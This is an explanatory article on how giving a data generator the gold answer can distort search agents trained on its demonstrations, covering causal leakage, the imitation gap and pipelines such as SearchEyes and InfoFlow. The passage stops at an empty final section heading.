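# Answer-aware and answer-blind agents: how knowing the answer while making training data can distort a search agent

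## Search agents and the answer they are not given

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by searching for information. It writes a little reasoning, runs a search, and reads the result, repeating these steps until it can answer. Builders often train these agents on example attempts, and the system that produces the examples may have the correct answer from the start, while the trained agent has to work without it. A system that already has the answer can write a search with very few wrong turns, and an agent trained on such searches may be badly prepared for questions whose answers it doesn't have.

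The loop dates from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a large model to write a thought, take an action such as a Wikipedia search, and then read the text that the search returned. A thought changes nothing outside the model and serves only to shape the next action. *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) still defines a search agent by this pattern.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. *GrepSeek* (Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $\tau = \{(t_i, a_i, o_i)\}_{i=1}^{T}$, where $t_i$ is the reasoning at step $i$, $a_i$ the action and $o_i$ the returned text. The agent draws each new step from $\pi_\theta(t_i, a_i \mid q, \tau_{<i})$, so the step depends on the question $q$, the steps already taken, and whatever the agent's weights hold.

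### One question, two searches

One question in *HotpotQA* (2018), a dataset of questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia passage, asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The gold answer, which is the reference answer stored with the question, is Delhi. To find it, a reader must first identify a "bridge" entity, The Oberoi Group, and then look up its head office. In a sample of the dataset, 42% of the questions required this kind of two-step lookup. *BRIEF* (2024), a paper on compressing retrieved text, reproduces the two passages, one connecting the family to the Group and the other giving the Group's head office as Delhi.

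Salemi and colleagues use the Oberoi question as a worked example in the instructions for the models that make their training data. Their agent searches 21 million Wikipedia passages with shell commands that mostly match exact strings, so the agent must already have each term it searches for. This makes it fairly easy to see what the agent must have known when it issued a command.

At the first turn, the agent has only the question. It can search for passages that contain both "Oberoi family" and "hotel". In the worked example, this search shows that the family is the majority shareholder in EIH Ltd, which owns The Oberoi Group. The agent can then use this new name to search for "Oberoi Group" together with "head office", which leads to the passage containing the answer, Delhi.

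| Turn | What the agent may know beforehand | What it does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question; common knowledge | Searches for "Oberoi family" and "hotel" | A passage that names The Oberoi Group |
| 2 | All of that, plus the name "The Oberoi Group" | Searches for "Oberoi Group" and "head office" | A passage that puts the head office in Delhi |
| 3 | All of that, plus the location of the head office | Answers "Delhi" | Nothing further |

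The second column is what Salemi and colleagues call the information frontier, which is everything the agent could legitimately know at a given turn. It includes the text of the question, anything in an earlier result, and common knowledge that an educated reader has without opening Wikipedia. Common knowledge includes the fact that Delhi is in India, but not that The Oberoi Group has its headquarters in Delhi.

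Suppose the first turn of a demonstration reads: "I need to locate article on Oberoi Group to find its headquarters." No result has mentioned an Oberoi Group yet, and the question refers only to the Oberoi family. Salemi and colleagues give this sentence as an example of a leak. The fault is called causal leakage, which occurs when a step is influenced by facts beyond its information frontier; "causal" refers only to the order in which information arrives. Their clean alternative begins "I need to find which hotel company the Oberoi family is part of" and justifies exactly the same command. Both versions lead to the right city, so a check of the final answer would pass either one. A command can also contain a leak, as it would if the agent's first search were for "Oberoi Group".

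A large language model may well remember The Oberoi Group from its pretraining, so when an agent names the company at turn one, a reader of the transcript can't tell whether the name came from memory or from a leaked answer. The frontier rule avoids this problem by ignoring what a particular model remembers. That seems reasonable for training data, since an agent is most useful on facts it has not memorised, but the rule is a fairly strict convention.

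A model is answer-aware at a step if it has the gold answer, or evidence that someone selected using the answer, while it writes or grades that step. It is answer-blind if it sees only the question and the results so far. Selected evidence counts because it can reveal the answer, as the passage on the Group's head office reveals "Delhi".

Answer-blind searching is also messier than the table suggests. In a worked example in *Hierarchical Abstract Tree for Cross-Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the first results for the Oberoi question are a hotel in Marshalltown, Iowa, a historic hotel called the Bond, and the Ritz-Carlton in Jakarta. The model judges that none of them concerns the Oberoi family and generates a follow-up question about which hotel company the family belongs to. The useful passage appears only after that question. A generator that already knows the answer would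 have little reason to include the failed first search, but handling useless results is a large part of a search agent's work. When Yao and colleagues examined 50 failed ReAct attempts on HotpotQA, they traced 23% to searches that returned nothing helpful.

### How training uses the gold answer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example trajectories token by token. In the notation above, it minimises $-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(t_i, a_i \mid q, \tau_{<i})$ over the examples. None of these terms is conditioned on the gold answer $y$, but $y$ influences the trajectories earlier, when somebody produces or picks them. If the producer was answer-aware, the steps come from a distribution $p(t_i, a_i \mid q, \tau_{<i}, y)$, and the agent has to fit them without $y$. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues,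 2026) describes the same mismatch in written reasoning without search. It calls the result post-hoc rationalization, meaning reasoning that justifies an already known answer and does nothing to find it. SFT cannot mark a leaked name as illegitimate, so the model just becomes more likely to write "Oberoi Group" in response to a question about the Oberoi family.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only questions with answers, not example trajectories, because the agent learns from its own scored attempts. Salemi and colleagues have the agent attempt each question five times, then score each answer by its word overlap with the gold answer, $F_1 = 2pr/(p+r)$. Here $p$ is the share of words in the agent's answer that match the gold answer, and $r$ is the share of gold words that the agent's answer covers. If the gold answer is "Delhi", then "Delhi" scores 1, "New Delhi" scores 2/3 because $p =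 1/2$ and $r = 1$, and "Mumbai" scores 0. An attempt that breaks the required format scores 0 regardless of its answer. Training then raises the probability of attempts that score above the average of the five and lowers the probability of the others. The agent never has the gold answer in its context, so every step stays answer-blind. However, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful search.

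RL avoids the mismatch, but builders still have reasons to want demonstrations. The original one was that a model fresh from pretraining doesn't know the format of valid commands. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, found this when they gave a model a text-based web browser, so they collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people. Few have the budget to do that for harder questions. Xu and colleagues call human annotation for deep search "prohibitively expensive" because the trajectories are so long. A demonstration also has to be complete to be useful. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a framework for generating synthetic data, says each record must preserve the reasoning turns, queries, tool calls and returned text, among other things. Its accepted trajectories average about 12 tool calls, so the answer can leak in at many more points than in the Oberoi question.

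The other reason is that RL from scratch can go badly wrong. Salemi and colleagues found that their untrained agent issued overly broad commands and retrieved so much text that even machines with as much as 1,024 GB of RAM ran out of memory. Their full procedure, SFT and then RL, averaged 0.5226 across eight benchmarks. Without SFT, the average was 0.3235, measured at the last checkpoint before training collapsed. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) reports a different collapse, in which the agent stopped searching late in RL-only training and just guessed.

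The evidence for an SFT "cold start" before RL is mixed. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), agents with and without one reached comparable final accuracy. The runs without it occasionally degenerated into garbled, unusable commands, which never happened with it, so the demonstrations mainly stabilised training. Salemi and colleagues found an exception to SFT's benefit on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that calls for long searches, where the agent without SFT scored 0.3988 and the full version 0.3422. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), about half of the papers it tabulates skip the cold start, while the rest report steadier and faster training. *Plan Before Search* (2026) describes SFT on a stronger model's trajectories as the default remedy when direct RL falls short. Demonstrations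 are probably worth having for complicated tools, but these comparisons are between training with and without them, so they can't separate the effect of an answer-aware author from the effect of having examples at all.

### Writing, selecting and grading

Builders put the gold answer to work in three ways, and the risk of leakage differs among them.

The most direct way to use a known answer is to write a demonstration with it. A model receives the question and its answer, "Delhi", and writes the reasoning and searches that lead there. This helps most on hard questions, where an answer-blind model might fail repeatedly and produce nothing to train on. But the answer can also leak into the demonstration most easily here, because the model has it in context while writing. For this reason, Salemi and colleagues split the work between an answer-aware Tutor, which finds the evidence, and an answer-blind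 Planner, which drafts the reasoning.

In selection, a model attempts the question, perhaps many times, without seeing the answer, and the builder then discards the attempts that got it wrong. Yao and colleagues gathered 3,000 trajectories this way to fine-tune smaller models, because annotating reasoning and actions by hand was too hard at scale. *OffSeeker* (2026) sampled trajectories from proprietary models and kept 33,000 after checks that included whether the answer was correct. *Reason Before You Retrieve* (2026), which covers questions about images, states that it uses the reference answer only to verify and filter, not to write the reasoning.

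Selecting attempts by their final answers cannot put a later fact into an earlier step, but it can still favor bad reasoning. The filter keeps an attempt that correctly guesses "Delhi" from memory after a useless search, and discards a careful attempt that ends in a misreading. Yao and colleagues read 50 ReAct attempts with correct answers and found hallucinated reasoning or facts in 6% of them. This rate is low, but it comes from one model on one dataset and depends on how easily a model can guess.

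Grading uses the known answer to score individual steps of the agent's own attempt, because a reward for the final answer gives little guidance about which searches were useful. *PBSD* (2026) raises this problem for trajectories with many searches. In on-policy distillation, a teacher scores the student's own output token by token. The teacher can be the same model with privileged information, meaning information that the student won't have when it is used. In *EviSD* (2026), the teacher receives the supporting evidence when it scores a search and the gold answer when it scores an answer.

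The student writes every word here, so its text can't contain a fact from the teacher's context. But the teacher's feedback can still reflect what the teacher knows. For example, a teacher that already has the passage linking the Oberoi family to The Oberoi Group will see a search for the family's company as redundant, even though the student's other steps depend on it. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* that teachers undervalue useful searches for this reason, and they support the claim with measurements.

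Training data made with knowledge of the answer may change how an agent searches without it, but the size of the effect is unclear. Peng and colleagues expect students of answer-aware reasoning to pick up a linear, confident, non-exploratory style that fails when the answer is unknown. A search agent with that habit might name entities before finding them, or give up on a question after one bad result. The general problem is called the imitation gap, which is the loss that remains when a learner copies a demonstrator who acts on information the learner cannot see. The damage may not be large, because builders filter their demonstrations and RL afterwards gives the agent practice at finding answers for itself. A higher benchmark score wouldn't settle the matter either way, because an agent can get more answers right and still search worse when its first guess fails.

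## Why copying a better-informed demonstrator can mislead

A student can copy a demonstrator faithfully only where both act on the same information. When the demonstrator also has the answer, some of its actions look arbitrary in the record because the reason for them is missing. SFT still fits those actions, so the student learns an average over the actions that different answers would have called for. This average can be a poor strategy even if every demonstration is good.

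### The averaged demonstrator

Let $h$ be the question and the steps so far, $a$ the next action, and $y$ the gold answer or evidence selected using it. An answer-aware demonstrator draws its action from $p(a \mid h, y)$, while the student must choose from $\pi(a \mid h)$. Usually more than one answer is compatible with $h$, and these answers occur in the training data with frequencies $P(y \mid h)$.

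The student therefore meets the same kind of history with different actions after it. SFT charges it $-\log \pi(a \mid h)$ for each action in the data, and the average charge is lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies of the actions:

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \sum_y P(y \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, y)$$

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved this for agents in partly visible environments. They called it policy averaging and also coined the term "imitation gap".

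The average loss at a step, in bits, is a sum of three quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 \pi(a \mid h)] = H(A \mid Y, h) + I(A; Y \mid h) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(A \mid Y, h)$ is the demonstrator's own randomness, such as wording the same search in two different ways. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$ measures how far the student is from the averaged demonstrator, and training can reduce it to zero. The mutual information $I(A; Y \mid h)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing the answer would help predict the next action. It doesn't depend on the student, so a larger model or more demonstrations of the same kind won't reduce it. It falls only if the student gets more information or if the demonstrator's actions depend less on the answer.

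Positive mutual information doesn't prove that the student will do badly. The student's performance depends on how well the averaged behavior works, and a small example shows that it can work badly.

### Three companies and one look-up

Suppose every question in a training set asks for the head office of some family's hotel company, and the question alone leaves three companies equally likely. Searching for the right company's head office always returns the answer, while searching for either of the others returns nothing useful.

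An informed demonstrator immediately searches for the right company. Each of the three candidates is the right one in a third of the questions, so the student learns to pick each with probability 1/3. The demonstrator's choices involve no randomness here, so all of the remaining loss, $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, is mutual information. No demonstration includes a search for which company the family owns, so the best-fitting student gives that search a probability of zero.

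A blind demonstrator has to find the company first. It looks up the family, and in 95% of cases the result includes the company's name. It then searches for that company's head office, or picks one of the three at random if the look-up failed. The look-up is the same whatever the answer, and the second search depends only on a result that the student can also read. The mutual information is zero at both steps, so the student can copy everything. The student's success rate is $0.95 + 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 96.7%.

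| | Student of the informed demonstrator | Student of the blind demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| First search | One of the three companies, at random | The family, to find its company |
| Mutual information at that step | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Searches used | 1 | 2 |
| Success rate | 33.3% | 96.7% |

The comparison is slightly unfair because the blind demonstrator's student gets two searches. If the informed demonstrator's student also got a second search and used it on a different company, it would succeed 66.7% of the time, and with a third search it would always succeed. Trying every candidate therefore works well when there are only three. With 50 candidates, three searches would succeed only 6% of the time, while the look-up would still succeed about 95% of the time. The informed demonstrator also never had a search fail, so its data contain no example of trying a different company after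 a failed search.

Someone inspecting the two sets of demonstrations might well prefer the informed ones, which are shorter and always correct.

Filtering by the final answer can cause the same problem without any answer-aware writer. If a blind model just guesses a company and the builder keeps only the correct attempts, every surviving attempt opens with the right company. These data are identical to the informed demonstrator's and carry the same 1.58 bits. But filtering helps when the model sometimes uses the look-up. If half of its attempts begin with a look-up and half with a guess, about 74% of the surviving attempts begin with a look-up.

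### From privileged information to self-delusion

In its original, more benign sense, "privileged information" meant the explanations, comments and comparisons that a teacher gives a learner along with the training examples (Vapnik and Vashist, *A new learning paradigm*, 2009). *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of predicting a patient's condition three weeks after surgery. The prediction rule can use only what doctors know before the operation, but the records of earlier patients also cover complications during and after it. Those records can help a learner find a good rule from fewer cases. In Vapnik and Izmailov's theory, an ideal teacher reduces the number of examples needed for a comparable error bound from about 100,000 to about 320.

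The surgery example has no imitation gap because the learner has to predict what happened to the patient, and that outcome is the same whether or not anyone consults the extra records. An answer-aware demonstrator, however, changes the target, because the student has to reproduce actions that the demonstrator would not have taken without the answer.

This second situation has come up in research on robots and simulated agents. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor with a goal at one end and an agent in the middle that can see only a short distance. A teacher that knows where the goal is walks straight to it. The best plan for an agent without that knowledge is to walk to either end and turn back if the goal isn't there, but the teacher never turns back. Its student moves left or right with equal probability until it gets close enough to see an end.

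In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call such teachers "impossibly good" because no learning algorithm can reproduce their behavior without the extra information. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues hid part of the task from the demonstrator, which then had to explore. Copies of these demonstrators did better on new tasks than copies of fully informed ones. In their theory, the generalization error scales with $\sqrt{I/m}$. Here $I$ measures how much the demonstrator knows about the task and $m$ counts the tasks in the training data, so halving the demonstrator's information reduces the error as much as doubling the number of tasks.

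Averaging explains the student's first guess, but things can also go wrong afterwards, as Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the right one. A model that has learned from the expert's record gives each box a probability of 1/2. If the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty. But if the model itself picks box 1 at random and treats this choice like any other entry in the record, it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model takes its own action as evidence about the world. The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which leaves the probability of each prize location $\theta$ unchanged: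 $P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta)$.

A search agent can make the same mistake. In the informed demonstrations, whenever the first search included a company name, that name was correct. A student that puts a random name in its first search can then treat the name as correct, because its training data contain no first search with a wrong name.

Search results may not correct this error. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied whether feedback helps in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, using a game with five levers, one of which is correct in each episode. The expert nearly always pulls the correct lever, and after each pull the player sees a signal, sometimes false, of whether the choice was right. In some settings, a learner that treated its own past pulls as the expert's picked a lever at random and stayed with it for 2,000 steps, despite constant signals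 that it was wrong. This behavior, which Swamy and colleagues call latching, gave it a success rate of 1/5.

Their formula shows when latching happens. Suppose the expert errs 5% of the time and the signal is false 5% of the time. Each repeated pull multiplies the learner's odds that the chosen lever is right by 76, while each negative signal divides them by only 19, so the learner grows more certain of a wrong choice the longer it plays. Latching became less common when the expert made more mistakes. An answer-aware demonstrator that never searches for the wrong company is about the worst case, and only very reliable feedback could outweigh it. In the three-company example, a latching student would stay at 33.3% however many searches it had.

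### What the student should get wrong

These results together predict four distortions in a search agent that has learned from answer-aware demonstrations.

- It will name entities before any result has mentioned them. This follows directly from the averaging, since the demonstrator's first searches contained such names and the student reproduces them at the same rate.
- It will skip verification. A demonstrator with the answer has little reason to confirm that it has found the right company, so its data contain few confirming searches. Self-delusion makes this worse, because a student that treats its own guess as evidence has nothing left to check.
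- It will seldom change direction. The demonstrator had few dead ends to back out of, and latching predicts that the student will carry on with its first guess even after poor results.
- It will write with more confidence than its success rate warrants.

The student would still write in the confident style that Peng and colleagues expect, even though averaging makes it less certain by spreading its probability over three companies. Averaging blurs only the parts of a demonstration that vary with the answer. If the demonstrator writes "I need the head office of" and then the correct name, only the name varies from question to question. The student copies the assured opening exactly and fills in the name more or less at random.

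All four come from simplified models in which the student starts with no behavioral tendencies. A pretrained language model already has many, so the distortions may well be weaker in practice.

### The same result for language models

In 2026 several groups derived the result again for language models, mostly for on-policy self-distillation. In this method, the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher also sees privileged information, usually a reference solution. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) trace the method to Vapnik and Vashist and count more than two hundred works on it.

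In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the training loss equals the loss for matching the averaged teacher plus the mutual information between the next token and the reference solution. No student, whatever its capacity, can remove the mutual information term. In their experiments, the divergence between teacher and student dropped for a few steps and then stayed near its starting level, whereas it fell steadily when the teacher had no privileged information.

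They also argue that the leftover loss actively harms the student. Averaged over all references, the gradient points toward the averaged teacher, but each update uses a single reference, which adds a deviation in that reference's direction. Early in training the useful part of the gradient dominates. Once the student is close to the averaged teacher, mostly the deviations remain. The student can't read the reference, so it can follow these deviations only by storing associations between questions and references in its weights. This would explain why one of their models referred to a "reference solution" it had never been given, and why accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The theorem establishes only the floor on the loss. The claim of harm rests on a further argument about how small errors accumulate during training, which is plausible but less secure. In *DemoPSD*, Li,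 Shi and colleagues (2026) adopt the mutual-information result, which they credit to Yang and colleagues, and respond by giving the teacher less weight at tokens where its prediction differs sharply from the student's.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, state the result most completely. Let $z$ be what the student sees, $R$ the privileged context, $A$ the next token and $q$ the teacher's distribution. Their proposition gives the best student as $p^*(\cdot \mid z) = \mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}[q(\cdot \mid z, R)]$ and the remaining loss as $I(A; R \mid Z = z)$. This is the same averaged demonstrator, but choosing tokens instead of searches. They add that the entropy of $p^*$ is at least the average entropy of the teacher's distributions, so a student that reaches this optimum is, on average, at least as uncertain about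 its next token as the teacher.

The closest parallel to search comes from answering questions about images. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies student models that see a whole image and learn from a teacher that sees an enlarged crop of the relevant part. That part takes up a median of 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. The student could get the same view with a zoom tool, but the teacher already has the crop and never zooms, so its answers don't demonstrate zooming. Four published student models with 4 billion parameters used the tool on 7.1% to 58.7% of questions, compared with 100% for the model they started from.

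Dai and colleagues also show that an extra view never increases the part of the loss that comes from missing information, and reduces it whenever the view changes the averaged teacher's prediction. In the three-company example, the look-up that the informed demonstrator skips would cut the mutual information from 1.58 bits to an average of 0.08, which makes it the most useful search for the student.

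### Where the argument stops holding

If the student has already learned the fact, seeing the answer does not improve its predictions. A model that has learned which company the Oberoi family owns can copy an early search for The Oberoi Group without guessing. Hossain and colleagues concede more generally that, because each of their problems has one fixed reference solution, a capable enough student could in principle work out what the reference contains. They measured how much the reference helped by cutting off the student's attempts at competition mathematics partway and letting the model finish them with and without the reference. On attempts that had originally failed, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the correct answer 77% of the time with the reference and 37% without it. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67% and 50%. On attempts that had originally succeeded,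 the reference made almost no difference to either model.

The gap therefore seems to shrink as models improve, at least in mathematics. Search agents may benefit less, because people use them largely for facts that no model has memorized. An agent that has learned to skip the look-up will do well on familiar companies but guess on obscure ones, and it may not be able to tell which are which.

The argument also fails at any step where the action doesn't depend on the answer, because access to the answer is harmless if it doesn't change what the demonstrator writes. For example, a demonstrator with "Delhi" in its context may still begin by searching for the Oberoi family and hotels, as a blind one would. The mutual information at that step is then zero.

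Finally, later training may correct the habit. Swamy and colleagues found that learners trained on the results of their own actions matched the expert in every version of the lever game where the signals carried any information. RL trains a search agent in this way. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) describes an extra round of RL as a common remedy for a gap that imitation can't close, and Weihs and colleagues cite the gap as a reason the extra round so often helps.

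RL can reward only what the agent tries, though. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a set of doors. One door gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code, which never changes and which the agent doesn't know. The others open freely. One of them, which changes each time, gives a reward of 2, and the rest give -2. A teacher that knows the good door always opens it. With four doors in total, its student picks among the three free ones at random and gets an average reward of -2/3, when it could have learned the code and earned 1 every time. To recover through RL, the student would have to stop choosing the free doors and then enter the full code by chance, so in this case it would have been better off without any demonstrations.

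A search agent is probably in a better position, since a pretrained model has some tendency to look things up and SFT is unlikely to remove it completely. How quickly RL can restore the habit depends on how much of it is left. With five attempts per question, as in the training by Salemi and colleagues, an agent that still begins with a look-up in 1% of attempts will produce at least one such attempt for RL to reward on only about 5% of questions. If it does so in 20% of attempts, the figure is about 67%. So a builder who relies on RL to repair the agent's search still has good reason to include look-ups in the demonstrations.

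## Choosing what the data generator may know

A generator that works without the answer demonstrates the look-ups a student needs, but it often fails on hard questions, and builders pay for the failed attempts too. Many builders therefore give it some help. They may use the answer only to choose among finished attempts, bias the search results towards the right documents, or give the agent a good query when it gets stuck. In the most extreme case, they let the generator write the whole search while seeing the answer. More help generally produces more usable examples per question, but it also gives the answer more ways to shape them.

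### Withholding the answer until the end

In *OneSearch-VL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent that answers questions about images and videos. Their expert model gets the visual input, the question and the search tools, and works until it answers or runs out of turns. A second model, GPT-4o, then compares the final response with the gold answer. Each attempt must also contain at least one effective tool call, stay consistent with what the tools returned, and avoid pointless repetition. The expert never had the gold answer in its context, so the builders don't need to remove it from the attempts that pass.

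*NeMo Data Designer* describes a similar pipeline for text. The pipeline builds questions from chains of four to eight linked facts in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and disguises the intermediate entities so that the agent can't simply follow the names. An agent then attempts each question with live web search. The 50,000 starting chains yielded 24,000 questions and about 7,000 usable trajectories, or roughly 29 trajectories per 100 questions.

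Selection is itself a mild use of the answer, because the gold answer decides which attempts the student gets to see. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance that a question survives $k$ attempts with at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the generator gets five tries at each question, a question it solves 5% of the time has a 23% chance of being kept, compared with 97% for one it solves 50% of the time. If the builder keeps every correct attempt, the harder question contributes 0.25 examples on average and the easier one 2.5, a ratio of ten to one. Keeping at most one correct attempt per question reduces the ratio to about four to one.

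Real questions vary widely in how often an agent solves them. In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, attempt about 6,000 difficult questions 16 times each without the answer. The average success rate was 56.7%. If every question had the same rate, 16 attempts would have solved practically all of them, but only 79.2% were solved even once. More than a fifth of the questions had success rates near zero, while about 30% had rates near 100%. Extra attempts help with the questions in between but do little for the hardest fifth.

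The filter also favors short searches. Successful trajectories in OpenResearcher averaged 38.4 tool calls and failed ones 71.7, so a student trained only on successes gets fewer long searches than the generator ran.

When a builder keeps only attempts with correct answers, lucky guesses make up a larger share of the kept attempts on hard questions. Suppose that an attempt which finds no evidence still guesses correctly 2% of the time. On a question that honest search solves half the time, guesses make up about 2% of the correct attempts. On one that honest search solves 5% of the time, they make up about 28%. More sampling doesn't change that share, so a builder who samples heavily to get correct attempts on hard questions also collects more guesses.

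Some attempts reach the right answer without sound searching or reasoning, and checking the process can remove some of them. The second check in OneSearch-VL rejects attempts that never searched effectively. In *InfoFlow*, Luo, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to discard attempts that reached the right answer by chance or through flawed reasoning. They ran two attempts at each of 18,000 tasks and kept about 3,450 trajectories, just under 10% of the attempts.

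It is not obvious that filtering by correctness is worth this much waste. For OpenResearcher, Li and colleagues trained the same student on three versions of their data and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Training trajectories | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct only | 54.81% |
| Incorrect only | 55.06% |
| All | 54.46% |

The student's base model scored 20.8%, so it learned a great deal from all three versions. The differences between the versions are too small to rank them. Li and colleagues suggest that a student can still learn search structure, what order to use tools in, and when to stop from failed attempts.

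This result comes from one student model on one benchmark, and the sets differ in more than correctness. The failed attempts come disproportionately from hard questions and long searches, which may make up for their wrong answers. The builders had already removed attempts with malformed tool calls or no conclusive answer, so even the incorrect set came from an agent that searched competently. A weak generator's failures would probably be worse training data. With a strong generator, though, keeping attempts regardless of correctness seems reasonable, and it avoids using the answer for selection.

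### Improving what search returns

An answer-blind attempt can fail just because the evidence isn't available. OpenResearcher's generator searches a fixed local collection, so its builders had to make sure the collection covered their questions. They ran a web search for each question, using the question joined with its gold answer as the query, and mixed the resulting 10,000 documents into 15 million ordinary web pages.

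The generator never saw those queries and had to find the documents with its own. Its steps therefore stay within the information frontier, even though the answer was used to help build the collection. The documents were already on the open web, so this seems about the most harmless way to use the answer.

Adding the documents was also important. Without them, the share of attempts that found a gold document fell from 29.54% to 1.73%, but the share that ended in the right answer fell only from 56.86% to 43.81%. Most of those correct answers must have come from other pages or from the generator's memory, and a filter on the final answer would have kept them all. The student trained on this data scored 6.35% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 20.8% for its base model.

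The size of that drop is a little hard to interpret because part of it may come from the amount of data. The comparison score, 54.81%, is identical to that of the main model, which was trained on about 55,000 trajectories, while the run without the documents used only four attempts per question. But a smaller dataset alone wouldn't obviously make a student worse than it was before training.

In *SearchEyes*, Jiao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) bias the search engine. They build questions about images by sampling paths through a knowledge graph, so they know every entity on the way to the answer. Whenever the generator searches, the engine triples the scores of these gold entities. The generator, GPT-4o, receives only the search results, in which the right documents turn up more often.

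Multiplying by three does more than it sounds, because of how the engine computes scores. It ranks each document $v$ twice for a query $q$, once by meaning and once by matching words, and adds up

$$\text{score}(q, v) = \sum_{r} \frac{1}{\kappa + \text{rank}_r(q, v)}$$

where $\kappa$ is a smoothing constant. With $\kappa = 60$, a common choice, a document that comes first in both rankings scores $2/61$, or 0.0328. A gold document in 122nd place in both scores only $2/182$, but the boost raises this to $6/182$, or 0.0330, which puts it at the top. Each search in SearchEyes returns five documents, so without the boost the agent would never have seen it.

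On the Oberoi question, a boosted search engine might well have returned The Oberoi Group on the first try. The record would then not have included the failed first search, which returned hotels in Iowa and Jakarta.

GPT-4o made eight attempts at each of 10,000 questions under these conditions. About 42% of the attempts reached the correct answer, which gave roughly 30,000 trajectories for training.

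Jiao and colleagues write that they strip the privileged conditions when they export the data. They do remove the short summaries of search results that GPT-4o read during generation, and the exported trajectories contain the raw results instead. By the paper's own definitions, however, those raw results came from the boosted engine. The student therefore learns from the boosted engine's results, even though it later searches with an ordinary engine.

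Every query follows from the question and from results that appear in the record, so this isn't causal leakage in the strict sense. But the record gives a distorted picture of how well the queries work. A student may learn that a vague query is good enough, and it will see few cases in which the generator had to reword one.

Rerunning the queries on the ordinary engine before export can introduce a worse fault than the one it is meant to fix. If the ordinary results lack the gold document, the next step in the trajectory will mention an entity that has not yet appeared in any result, which is causal leakage. A builder could keep only the trajectories in which every entity still appears in a result before the agent mentions it, but this would lose some of the extra trajectories gained from the boost.

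Removing the boost lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks from 61.8 to 57.1, so it helped on balance. Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to easy examples dominating the unboosted data, as the selection arithmetic would predict. The benchmarks used ordinary web search, so the student trained on boosted searches could still work without the boost. But the agent that scored 61.8 had also gone through RL with an unboosted engine, which may have corrected some of what it learned from the boosted examples.

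### Handing the agent a query

InfoFlow helps only struggling agents, and does so during RL. Each training question comes with a tree of the facts that lead to its answer. Before training, a language model reads this tree and writes guiding queries for the difficult steps. If the agent hasn't answered after five turns, the system keeps the agent's latest reasoning but replaces its search with the guiding queries. The agent reads the results and continues by itself. It doesn't get these queries after training.

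The instructions for writing these queries forbid naming the entity that the query should find. Some of the resulting queries are harmless. For example, one question asks about a racehorse whose sire won the 1941 Epsom Derby, and the hint is "horse that won the 1941 Epsom Derby", which any careful reader of the question could have written.

Another question asks for a literary genre defined by a novelist who was mentored by Charles Dickens and used the legend of the Hope Diamond in a novel. The hint is "novelist mentored by Charles Dickens who wrote The Moonstone". The question never mentions *The Moonstone*, so the hint goes beyond the information frontier unless an earlier search returned the title. The agent also earns partial credit for naming sub-goals in its reasoning, and the title is one of them, so the hint can give away part of the reward.

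How much of this the agent learns depends on the training loss. If the loss includes an inserted query as though the agent had written it, training on a successful attempt makes the agent more likely to write "The Moonstone" unprompted. A builder can prevent this by leaving the inserted words out of the loss.

The RL method in InfoFlow gives each attempt a single score, so when a hint makes a search succeed, training also reinforces the five unproductive turns before the hint. The agent may be learning to wait for help that it won't get after training.

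The measurements suggest that the benefit outweighs this. In *Reinforcing Agentic Search Via Reward Density Optimization*, Luo, Qian and colleagues (2026), the published version of the work, compare the hints with a plain prompt to try again from another angle. They ran this test before RL, with four attempts per question:

| Help for a stuck agent | Average accuracy | Questions with no correct attempt |
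|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| A prompt to try another angle | 35.0% | 45.6% |
| Guiding queries | 39.1% | 42.1% |

The plain prompt accounts for only 0.7 of the 4.8 points gained, so most of the improvement came from the information in the queries. Some of the improvement also lasted. In the earlier version, Luo and colleagues found that training without hints lowered BrowseComp-Plus accuracy from 23.2% to 20.1%, but barely changed the average on seven mostly easier benchmarks (46.2 to 45.8).

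### Writing the search from a known answer

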